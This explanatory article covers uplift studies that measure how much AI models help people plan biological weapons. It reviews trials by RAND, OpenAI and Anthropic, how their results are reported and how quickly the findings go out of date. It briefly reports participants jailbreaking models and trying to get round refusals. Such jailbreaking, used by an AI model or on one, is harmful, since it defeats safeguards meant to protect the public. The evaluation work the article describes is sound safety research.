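# How Quickly Findings on AI Help with Biological Weapons Go Out of Date

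## What an uplift study measures and why its result has a date

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, contain a great deal of knowledge about biology. The same knowledge that helps a student grow cells or a company make a vaccine could help someone make a biological weapon. Since about 2023, researchers have run experiments to measure the models' *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Most of these experiments are randomised controlled trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets the model, so a difference between the groups' results probably comes from the model and not from the people.

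Governments and companies rely on the results. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*). Developers' own safety policies also set *concern thresholds*, levels of capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Many of these thresholds refer to how much a model adds to what people can do, so an uplift study is a fairly direct test of whether a model has crossed one.

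Researchers test the models that exist when the trial starts. By the time the results are published, stronger models are often available.

### The groups and the task

An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people relative to a comparison group, usually an *internet-only group* whose members may use search engines, encyclopaedias and videos but no AI model. A comparison with people who have no resources would overstate the model's effect, since anyone planning harm already has access to the web.

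Participants are usually either novices, with little or no laboratory experience, or experts, often biologists with doctorates. A large effect on novices would mean that more people could attempt something dangerous, while among experts it would mean that the people already closest to succeeding had got closer. You can infer little about one group from results for the other.

An uplift study can test people on paper or in a laboratory. In an *on-paper trial*, participants answer questions or write plans, and graders mark them. In a *wet-lab trial*, participants do the physical work and someone checks the biological result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week wet-lab trial with 153 novices. On-paper trials are quicker and can include more people, but a plan that reads well can still fail when someone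 without laboratory experience tries to carry it out.

Both kinds differ from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions that researchers give to the model alone and score the same way each time. A benchmark is easy to rerun on the next model, but it leaves out users, who vary a lot in what they get out of a model. Getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, settings or practice, is called *elicitation*. Luca Righetti, who helped run the 153-person trial, wrote in a 2026 post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that such trials measure the combination of a model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. A poor result can therefore come from a weak model or from participants who didn't get its best performance.

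*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a list of 33 recommendations for people who design these trials, collects conflicting uses of the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which is a different quantity. The term also implies a gain, but some trials find that people do no better with the model, or do worse.

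### Ratio and difference

Researchers report uplift in two main ways. The *uplift ratio* is the success rate or score of the group with AI divided by that of the group without it. The difference is the first group's figure minus the second's, in percentage points or marks. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same result. In both invented studies below, AI doubles the success rate.

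| Invented study | Internet-only group | Group with AI | Uplift ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 people | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points | 50 | about 430 |
| Easier task | 40% | 80% | 2 | 40 points | 400 | about 20 |

Readers need the ratio to multiply an existing estimate of the risk without AI, and the difference to know how many more people would succeed. They can calculate one from the other only if the study also reports the internet-only figure.

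The highest possible ratio also depends on how many people in the internet-only group succeed. If 40% do, the ratio can't exceed 2.5, because the group with the model can't do better than 100%. If only 5% do, it can reach 20. So a falling ratio over several studies might mean weaker models, or just easier tasks.

Scores are harder to interpret than success rates. If graders give the average plan 20 marks out of 100 without AI and 50 with it, the ratio is 2.5. If they then add ten marks to every plan for presentation, the ratio falls to 2, even though the plans are the same and the difference is still 30 marks. A plan that scores 50 also does not necessarily work half the time, or at all.

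For reasons like these, the *Principles and Guidelines* recommend that researchers report the effect in its original units, along with a standardised measure and a confidence interval. In practice, reporting is much less consistent. In a comparison table of uplift studies from 2023 to 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one study that compared mean scores, another that gave ratios and a third that counted passes and failures. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The numbers of participants in the same table include 8, 10, 57 and 100.

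Those sizes matter because of the last column of the invented example. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The people needed in each group are then roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The bottom of the fraction is the difference squared, so small differences are very expensive to find. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants. Split into two equal groups, a trial of that size would detect the move from 5% to 10% only about one time in six. In the other five it would probably end in a *null result*: no statistically significant difference, even though the model had doubled the success rate.

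Researchers disagree about what to do with this. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend a stricter standard for new claims, a false-alarm risk of 0.5%, which means the hard task would need more than 700 people per group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small pilot trial that tested a protocol on volunteers. It concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should instead describe how AI changes what people do. It also argues that regulators do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. With ten participants, description is surely the better use of the data. But applying a concern threshold requires something close to a go or no-go answer, and whoever has to give it will want to know how large an effect the study could have missed.

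### From design to publication

The slow parts of an uplift study mostly come before and after the experiment. Researchers first choose the kind of misuse they are worried about, find safe tasks that resemble it, and decide what will count as success. They pilot the tasks, because early versions tend to go wrong, and an ethics board reviews the plan. The researchers then recruit participants, run the trial, and have the work graded, ideally by people who don't know which group produced it. Finally, they analyze the results, write them up, and often decide what is too sensitive to publish.

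Some studies are never published. Of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine were public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons.

Righetti reports that the 153-person trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, some of it spent on problems that a second team could skip. The laboratory sessions lasted eight weeks, and the paper is dated almost six months after the last one. Four new frontier models, the field's term for the most capable models, came out while the trial was running.

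Epoch AI, a research organisation, has measured more systematically how quickly the leading model changes. It combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in July 2026 it published how long each model had held the top score. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led for 352 days. From then until June 2026, 17 more models took the lead, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about seven times during a year-long study.

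This count somewhat overstates the turnover. Epoch AI treats any rise in the score as a change at the top, even one smaller than the margin of error, and notes that stricter counting would moderately lengthen several of the leads. Seven new leaders also do not amount to seven *model generations*, meaning sets of leading models that last until clearly stronger ones replace them. The top score itself is a useful second measure, and Epoch AI finds that it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026 scores 161. The index measures general ability, so it gives only a rough idea of how fast help with biology improves.

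### Age at publication

A finding's *age at publication* is the time from the release of the tested model to the publication of the study. If a study offers its participants several models, its finding has a separate age for each.

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model on 1 March. A research team that has its tasks and ethics approval ready picks the model, recruits through the spring and starts an eight-week trial on 1 June. Grading, analysis and writing take another four months, and the paper appears on 1 December. Counted from the model's release, the finding is already nine months old, and at Epoch AI's median pace the lead has changed five or six times. The trial took only eight of those 39 weeks, so running it in half the time would still have left the finding more than eight months old at publication. Anyone who cites the paper the following summer is citing a finding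 well over a year old, although the paper itself is less than a year old.

If developers test a model before release and publish the result on launch day, the result is current when it appears. But according to Righetti, they typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. That is enough time for benchmarks and perhaps a short on-paper trial, but hardly enough for two months of lab work. He proposes running large trials about twice a year alongside the quick tests.

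A study's age matters most when the study finds that a model has crossed a concern threshold. In the invented case, the public would have had that model for nine months before anyone published the warning. Safeguards also take time to build. Filters that screen conversations for dangerous biology take months, so Righetti wants developers to have safeguards working before a trial shows they are needed.

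### How a finding ages

Suppose that in a trial, 10% of the internet-only group and 20% of the group with AI complete a task. That result can go out of date in three different ways.

An uplift result most obviously goes out of date when a stronger model appears. If 20% of participants succeeded with the tested model, 35% of the same people might succeed with the newer one, and the old figure would describe a product that few still use. Smaller changes can happen during a study, because companies sometimes update models and safety filters without changing the model's name. Paskov and colleagues rated nine difficulties of uplift research by how specific they are to language models, and gave the top rating only to the difficulty of keeping the tested system the same throughout a study. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing a fixed, dated version of the model, but their result can still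 go out of date when the next model is released.

People can also learn to get more out of the same model. Participants in a trial may have used it for a few hours or a few weeks, while a determined person outside the trial has no time limit. Righetti adds that other companies could take months to build tools on top of a model that make it more useful. If practice and better tools raise the group with AI from 20% to 28%, the original finding was too low even for the model tested. Benchmark scores wouldn't reflect this, since the model hasn't changed.

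An uplift result also depends on how much the comparison group uses AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that companies are building AI into search engines and that more and more online text comes from AI, so people in the control group encounter it without opening a chatbot. They may also use a chatbot at home after the day's session. If this lifts the internet-only group's success rate from 10% to 18% while the group with AI stays at 20%, the uplift ratio falls from 2 to 1.1 and the difference from ten percentage points to two. The measured uplift nearly disappears, although nobody has become less capable and eight more people in every hundred can now do the task with an ordinary web search.

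In practice all of these happen at once. If the team repeated its trial a year later with a newer model, it might find success rates of 18% in the internet-only group and 36% in the group with AI. The ratio would again be 2, although people with AI would succeed almost twice as often as before. The team couldn't tell how much of the rise from 20% to 36% came from the newer model and how much from more practised users unless it also gave some of the new participants the old model.

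## RAND's 2024 finding of no added risk and its 2025 change of view

Two RAND publications reach opposite conclusions about whether language models help people prepare a biological attack. In January 2024, RAND researchers reported that teams with a model wrote attack plans no better than those of teams without one. In 2025, two other researchers, also writing for RAND, concluded that models already on the market increased the risk. Models improved between the two publications, but that explains only part of the disagreement, because the two groups also asked different questions and used different kinds of evidence.

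### The 2024 trial

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, described an on-paper trial in which researchers played attackers. The 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, worked in 15 teams of three. The main comparison used 12 of these teams, and the organisers aimed to give each one a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one who knew language models well.

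The organisers wrote four scenarios, each setting out an attacker's aims, target and resources. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and another model, LLM B. Teams were assigned at random. Members had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours each, to write a plan.

Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). Four judged the biology and four judged the operation, meaning everything else an attack would need. They submitted scores, met for two days to argue about the highest and lowest ones, and then scored the plans again. Each plan's *viability* was the geometric mean of its two scores (the square root of their product). This lowers the result for uneven plans, because an attack fails if either half fails. A plan with 3 for biology and 3 for operations gets 3.0, while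 a plan with 5 and 1 gets only 2.2.

| Group | Teams | Biology | Operations | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |
| Both model groups | 8 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.30 |

On average, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower for viability than teams with only the internet. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams using LLM A scored slightly higher than the internet-only group and teams using LLM B somewhat lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The largest gain with a model was 0.88 points on operations, for teams using LLM A (p = 0.14).

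This null result comes from 12 teams and does not rule out a meaningful gain. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would have moved the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, which on their scale is a better plan but still one with multiple flaws. Their first key finding about AI models, that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier", is therefore stronger than the comparison of scores can support.

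RAND had other grounds for its 2024 finding. Its researchers reviewed the chat logs and found no critical information that gave the teams with a model a meaningful advantage over a web search. No team, with or without a model, produced a plan that the experts considered good enough to carry out. A bigger sample would have narrowed the interval around the 0.22, but it would not have made any of those plans workable.

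A team's members seem to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on one of the four scenarios. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans scored 1.25 and 2.12, the lowest and third-lowest of all 15. The third knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest in the study. Its members were good at *jailbreaking* (getting a model to answer questions it is supposed to refuse), but judging by the logs and interviews, its score came from careful reading of published research. Only four experts marked that plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would have put it behind the best of the 12 main teams, which scored 5.11.

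### Refusals and the models of 2023

LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its teams went back to ordinary searching. One reported that it "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B answered more readily, but it gave useful material in small pieces, and users had to check its answers. The LLM B team in the first scenario said it had got the information it needed, but it received the lowest viability score of the 12.

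The trial therefore measured two products with their safeguards on. If a model refuses to help, a trial like this will find little uplift however much the model knows, and the finding can go out of date when a company loosens its filters, even if the model is no more capable. Mouton and colleagues did not test models without safeguards or models trained further for the purpose. The jailbreaking team's results are some evidence that refusals weren't hiding a large effect, but there was only one such team.

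Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far attack planning lay beyond the models they tested. The next versions might manage it, or it might be too complex for any language model ever to manage. They called it an open question whether their finding would last, and wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

RAND's 2024 finding was more current when it was published than most uplift findings. The published chat excerpts date from August and September 2023, about four to five months before the report. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 was the strongest model on sale during the trial and still the strongest in January 2024, when the report came out. But RAND did not name the two models it tested, calling them LLM A and LLM B, because it did not want readers to draw conclusions about particular products. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-4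 was one of them, or test the models' successors to see what has changed.

### The 2025 paper

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) examined three models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and the updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They posted a first version in June 2025, as *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, and RAND published the final one on 31 December, when all three models were at least a year old.

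Developers' safety assessments often treat *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, as a barrier: a chatbot can describe a procedure, but a novice will still fail at the bench. Brent and McKelvey mainly dispute this assumption, which they think is mistaken. They draw on past attempts to write down how scientists produce viruses, and on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who in 2011 built a bomb from explosives he had made himself with help from online sources. From these examples they list "elements of success", such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, which a model could explain in words. They then talked with the three models about a laboratory task on a known virus, a stand-in for work on others, and reported that all three gave accurate guidance.

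From this they conclude that existing assessments underestimate the risk, and that developers should stop assuming that the need for tacit knowledge will protect anyone. They want benchmarks that cover every element on their list. In the June version they conceded that it might already be too late to make meaningful use of such benchmarks.

Brent and McKelvey's evidence consists of a historical case and their own conversations with models. They had no comparison group, so they did not measure uplift. Their argument also depends a good deal on what counts as tacit. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author, explains that the RAND definition implies that knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. If a model can describe a step accurately, then the knowledge in that description was never out of reach. But conversations with a model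 can't show whether a novice who reads the description can perform the step.

The bomb-maker's case only partly supports the claim about AI. It shows that a determined amateur can acquire difficult technical skills without a teacher. But he did so in 2011 without a language model, so he is an example of what the internet-only group can achieve. According to the same post, his notes also show him repeatedly troubleshooting and choosing between alternatives, which sounds a lot like building tacit knowledge through practice. And we can't tell from one success how many people tried and failed. Mouton and colleagues had cited a terrorism database in which only 36 of 209,706 attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero.

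By contrast, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article from Georgetown University, argues that assessments of AI risk give too little weight to tacit knowledge and neglect the difficulty of joining all the stages of a weapons programme.

### How much newer models explain

RAND's 2024 and 2025 studies used different methods as well as different models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of newer models. The 2024 study ran a randomised trial with models from 2023, while the 2025 study used expert conversations with models from 2024. Neither publication includes a comparison that keeps the method the same, such as putting Brent and McKelvey's questions to a model from the summer of 2023 or rerunning the 2024 trial with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

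Had RAND used its 2025 method in 2023, it might well have found the models' outputs worrying. Mouton and colleagues found several of what they called "unfortunate outputs", in which a model discussed parts of an attack or gave simple instructions. They did not count these as harmful, because similar information was available online. Brent and McKelvey instead ask whether a model can guide someone through the work, regardless of what a search engine can find.

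The models also seem to have improved. In 2023, some of LLM B's users complained that its answers were inconsistent and took time to verify, whereas Brent and McKelvey reported accurate guidance from three models, though on a narrower task. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, found that general-purpose models had improved substantially since May 2024 on tests of expertise relevant to biological weapons. These gains make it plausible that a 2024 model would give better answers than a 2023 one, but not that a team of three would write a better plan with it.

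The guidance in 2025 was accurate, probably because the models were newer. Because the method had also changed, accurate guidance was enough for Brent and McKelvey to conclude that the risk had risen.

RAND did have a more direct way to measure the models' share. On the day the first version of the paper appeared, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), including McKelvey, published *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, which described how to assess models' biological knowledge and laboratory instructions without relying on costly human experts. Researchers could use this kind of grading on a 2023 model and a 2024 model in the same week to see how much the instructions had improved.

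### The December 2024 review

Between the two RAND publications, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and found it too immature to support the popular concern about AI and biological risk. Its 13 authors included academics and four people from Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop language models. The review also covered specialised biological design tools, but only its findings on chatbots and access to information are relevant here.

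Peppin and colleagues found four uplift studies. One, from 2023, gave undergraduates a chatbot and had no comparison group. The others were the RAND trial, a trial of 100 people that OpenAI published in the same month, and a brief account by Anthropic of "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model. Peppin and colleagues reported that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. This oversimplifies the evidence, because RAND's teams did slightly worse with a model and Anthropic had not published enough for anyone to judge significance.

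Peppin and colleagues concluded that "current, publicly available LLMs" did not meaningfully increase the risk, a finding that depended on the models of the day. The trials behind it had tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and two models that RAND did not name. By December 2024, the public could also use Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and six months later Brent and McKelvey reached the opposite conclusion about those three. Because the two papers disagree about the same models, newer models can't be the reason. Peppin and colleagues had extended results from older models to the ones then on sale, none of which appears in their table of trials. They said they were drawing no conclusions about future models. They also relied on OpenAI's own rating of its o1 models as a limited risk, and OpenAI rated later models as high-risk in 2025.

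Their objections to the studies' methods would still apply if the researchers had tested a better chatbot. The samples were small, companies had left out details of their methods, and Gryphon Scientific had taken part in three of the four studies. No group in the RAND trial used a model without internet access, so the trial could not show how much a model helps by itself. The objection to the 2023 student study was that nobody had checked what the students could have found online, and it also applies to Brent and McKelvey's conversations.

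Peppin and colleagues also complained that every study looked only at help with information, although an attacker would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent. They knew of no study that linked such help to success at those later steps. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was partly an attempt to fill that gap.

Some of the practical barriers in their argument may go out of date sooner than others. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials required. The next language model will be no more able than GPT-4 to provide equipment or a laboratory, but a model that is good enough at teaching skills could add to the 30,000. Brent and McKelvey and their critics disagree about whether any model is that good, and in 2026 researchers looked for an answer in the transcripts of the 153-novice trial.

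## OpenAI's path from mild uplift in 2024 to a high-risk rating in 2025

In the same month as RAND's trial, OpenAI published its own and concluded that GPT-4 gave people "at most a mild uplift" in creating a biological threat. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent and, as a precaution, treated it as a model that could help novices make known biological weapons. OpenAI has not published results from the same test on both models. It based the later decision mostly on question tests, expert opinion and how close its earlier models had come to that capability.

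### The trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an on-paper trial with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4. They wanted a "tripwire" that would warn the company when a model made dangerous information easier to get.

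Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had supplied some of RAND's participants, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one plan. Participants worked alone for up to five hours, and most needed about three. A Gryphon virologist, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether they contained all the key steps) and completeness (whether they contained the details needed to carry out those steps). A second expert checked the scores.

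| Cohort | Version of GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research-only | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Standard | 0.25 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 did not make people faster or their answers more original. Part of the gain in completeness may come from models writing long answers, while people searching the web don't always write down everything they find.

The experts gained more than the students, but they also had a different model. OpenAI gave the experts a research-only version that answered dangerous questions, and gave the students the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and some students spent a lot of time trying to get round the safeguards. The trial therefore can't show whether the experts gained more because they knew more biology or because their model refused less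 often. The students also weren't really novices. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI admitted that they were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

OpenAI compared the groups separately on five measures (the other three were originality, time and self-rated difficulty), for five tasks and two cohorts, which makes 50 comparisons. With a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, a model that gave no help would still produce two or three significant results by chance, on average. OpenAI therefore applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. If they counted all 50, the threshold was p < 0.001, which is very hard to reach with 25 people per group, and no comparison reached it.

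Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected to the study's correction for multiple comparisons. He argued that it suits searches through many unrelated comparisons, whereas this study had one obvious question. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the results would have been significant without the correction. OpenAI had conceded in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would pass an uncorrected test. It kept the correction, but argued that significance tests guard against false alarms, while missed dangers may do far more harm.

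The sample was small for any statistical test. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, the level at which it thought an answer became worrying. On the formulation task, one of the 25 experts with only the internet scored that high, compared with four of the 25 with GPT-4. That is an uplift ratio of 4 and a difference of 12 percentage points. By the formula in the first section, a trial would need about 94 people per group to detect such a difference reliably. OpenAI said it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous, so even with a significant result it would not have known whether to act.

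### The ratings from GPT-4o to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI rates its models under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In 2024 the policy had four levels for each kind of risk: Low, Medium, High and Critical. For biology, Medium meant a model could meaningfully help experts create a known threat, and High meant it could enable someone with only basic training to do so. OpenAI said at the time that it could release a model only if safeguards kept the risk at Medium or below.

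| Model | Date of rating | Biology rating | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low | Randomised test with experts and novices, question tests |
| o1-preview and o1 | September and December 2024 | Medium | Expert judgement, question tests |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Question tests |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Treated as High | Question tests, expert judgement, closeness of earlier models to High |

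OpenAI came closest to repeating its trial when it tested GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only version of GPT-4o. The questions again covered the five stages, and Gryphon again helped write them. The report describes the test in one paragraph and a chart, which shows novices passing roughly 20% to 30% of the time with the internet and 50% to 70% with the model's help.

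That gap looks larger than any in the January trial, but OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low, writing only that the model did not advance threat creation enough to reach Medium. OpenAI did not say how many people took part, and it reported pass rates instead of scores out of ten, so readers cannot compare the result with the January gains of 0.88 and 0.25 to see how much had changed.

OpenAI raised the rating to Medium with o1-preview in September 2024 and kept it there for the full o1 in December. The o1 models were OpenAI's first to work through a problem at length before answering. In one exercise, experts from Signature Science, a national security contractor, tried 34 scenarios to see whether o1 without its safeguards could help design new chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI reported that the experts rated 22 scenarios Medium, 12 Low and none High.

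OpenAI also kept o1-preview below High because, it said, making a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. The company had not tested this claim on novices and relied instead on three multiple-choice tests. On one of them, about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, o1-preview scored 81%, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access. The evidence that o1-preview was not High was therefore rather weak too.

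Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, stayed at Medium in February 2025. But OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known threats, and that it expected them to reach the High level soon. It based this forecast mainly on how models answered questions by themselves. Two months later OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its framework, leaving High and Critical.

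In the spring of 2025, OpenAI published less about its tests. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, counted four biological evaluations for o3 and o4-mini, released in April, and found that the section describing them was shorter than the one for o1. Benchmarks made up about half of OpenAI's biological evaluations. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach High (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI was already preparing safeguards and wrote that it was not acceptable to wait to see whether a biological attack occurred before deciding how strong to make them.

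ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for users, followed on 17 July. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. The model was slightly more capable than predecessors that were already close to the threshold, and OpenAI argued that several small improvements could together take a model past it. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 in May.

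The test results gave that argument only moderate support. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology questions. It outscored them on an open-ended test about faulty laboratory procedures, but scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that it performed roughly as well as o3, except on tasks that required searching many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5.

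Seven outside experts also each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse. They saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, partly because the model got some details wrong in ways that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. These opinions fit the old definition of Medium, which was help for people with training, better than they fit High.

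### Whether OpenAI repeated the trial

OpenAI had planned to repeat its 2024 GPT-4 trial, using the data to decide how many people the next one needed. Its researchers kept the first trial small partly because each run would expose another group of people to dangerous information. They also found that trials with human participants were expensive. After the brief GPT-4o test, OpenAI released o1, deep research, o3 and ChatGPT agent without publishing another trial of that kind. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still cites the GPT-4 trial when it discusses how much models help people.

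In 2024 OpenAI also said it was developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers there published a small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, in December 2025, five months after OpenAI's high-risk rating. It is unclear whether the pilot grew out of that plan.

OpenAI did test novices with ChatGPT agent, but to answer a different question. People without a background in the field took two one-hour quizzes about known biological agents, one with search engines but no language model and the other with ChatGPT agent available. For the first biological agent, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. For the second, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. Each of the four groups had between 33 and 48 people.

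OpenAI had designed the quizzes to detect a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations. The results make an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. The participants, like RAND's teams, used the product with its safeguards on, because OpenAI was checking whether the safeguards worked. The quizzes therefore don't measure how much the model could have helped without them, which is what OpenAI's rating depends on.

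After the 2024 trial, OpenAI kept asking long questions about the same five stages, but it put them to the models alone and had another model mark the answers. This costs less and exposes nobody to the information. In 2024, though, OpenAI had argued that only tests with people could fully measure access to information, because people rephrase questions, correct mistakes and follow up. Its own figures suggest that this matters. The GPT-4o chart showed novices passing more than half the time with the model's help. A month later, the o1-preview system card reported that GPT-4o alone scored close to 0% on long-form questions, although OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between.

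Even the model-only scores aren't always measured under the same conditions. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025), the company's own models could browse the web during the test, but the three competing models could not.

The move from "at most" mild uplift to High is therefore a change in OpenAI's judgement, and no one can say how much of it reflects a rise in uplift. As with RAND's two publications, the method changed along with the models. The 2024 study tested people using a model, while the 2025 evaluations mostly tested models alone. The question also changed, from how much GPT-4 helped experts and students to whether OpenAI could still rule out serious help to novices. Measuring a rise would require testing both GPT-4 and a 2025 model with similar participants, on the 2024 tasks or new ones of equal difficulty. OpenAI's reasons for its rating would have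 been the same whether a person gained 0.9 marks from ChatGPT agent or 4.

OpenAI's precaution is still defensible, since a full trial would probably not have produced results until long after the launch. But the rating is not a trial result. In July, Fortune (2025) wrote that the High classification meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which is more than OpenAI had claimed.

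### Ratings since ChatGPT agent

In August 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology too, and repeated that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. It also treated later models in the series as High, including GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and then GPT-5.5. The only higher level is Critical, which in biology roughly means that a model could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous agent, or could make a dangerous agent with laboratory equipment and no human help. Models stay at High however much they improve until they reach Critical, so a High rating in 2026 doesn't show whether a model helps novices more than ChatGPT agent did.

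## Anthropic's repeated trials, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic kept running trials with people after OpenAI had mostly moved on to testing models alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers from July of that year, lists a trial only for Anthropic. (It leaves out OpenAI's GPT-4 trial of 2024.)

Anthropic publishes its results in the system cards that accompany its models, so they are about as current as uplift findings get. But participants use a slightly earlier version of the model, because a trial takes longer than an automated test. Anthropic compared the two versions of Claude Opus 4.5 on automated tests and found that they performed equally well. It did not directly compare the versions of Claude Mythos 5, but expected them to be similar.

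### The novice trials and Claude Opus 4

In the early rounds, novices planned how a hypothetical attacker would acquire a biological weapon. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its model helped them a little, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Anthropic described the next round in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through the companies SepalAI and Mercor, had up to two days to write a detailed plan. One group had only basic internet resources. The others could also use Claude and its research tools, with the model's safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps.

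The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Deloitte had updated its rubric since the previous round, and the ratio for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 under the new version. Every participant made critical errors, including those who had a model.

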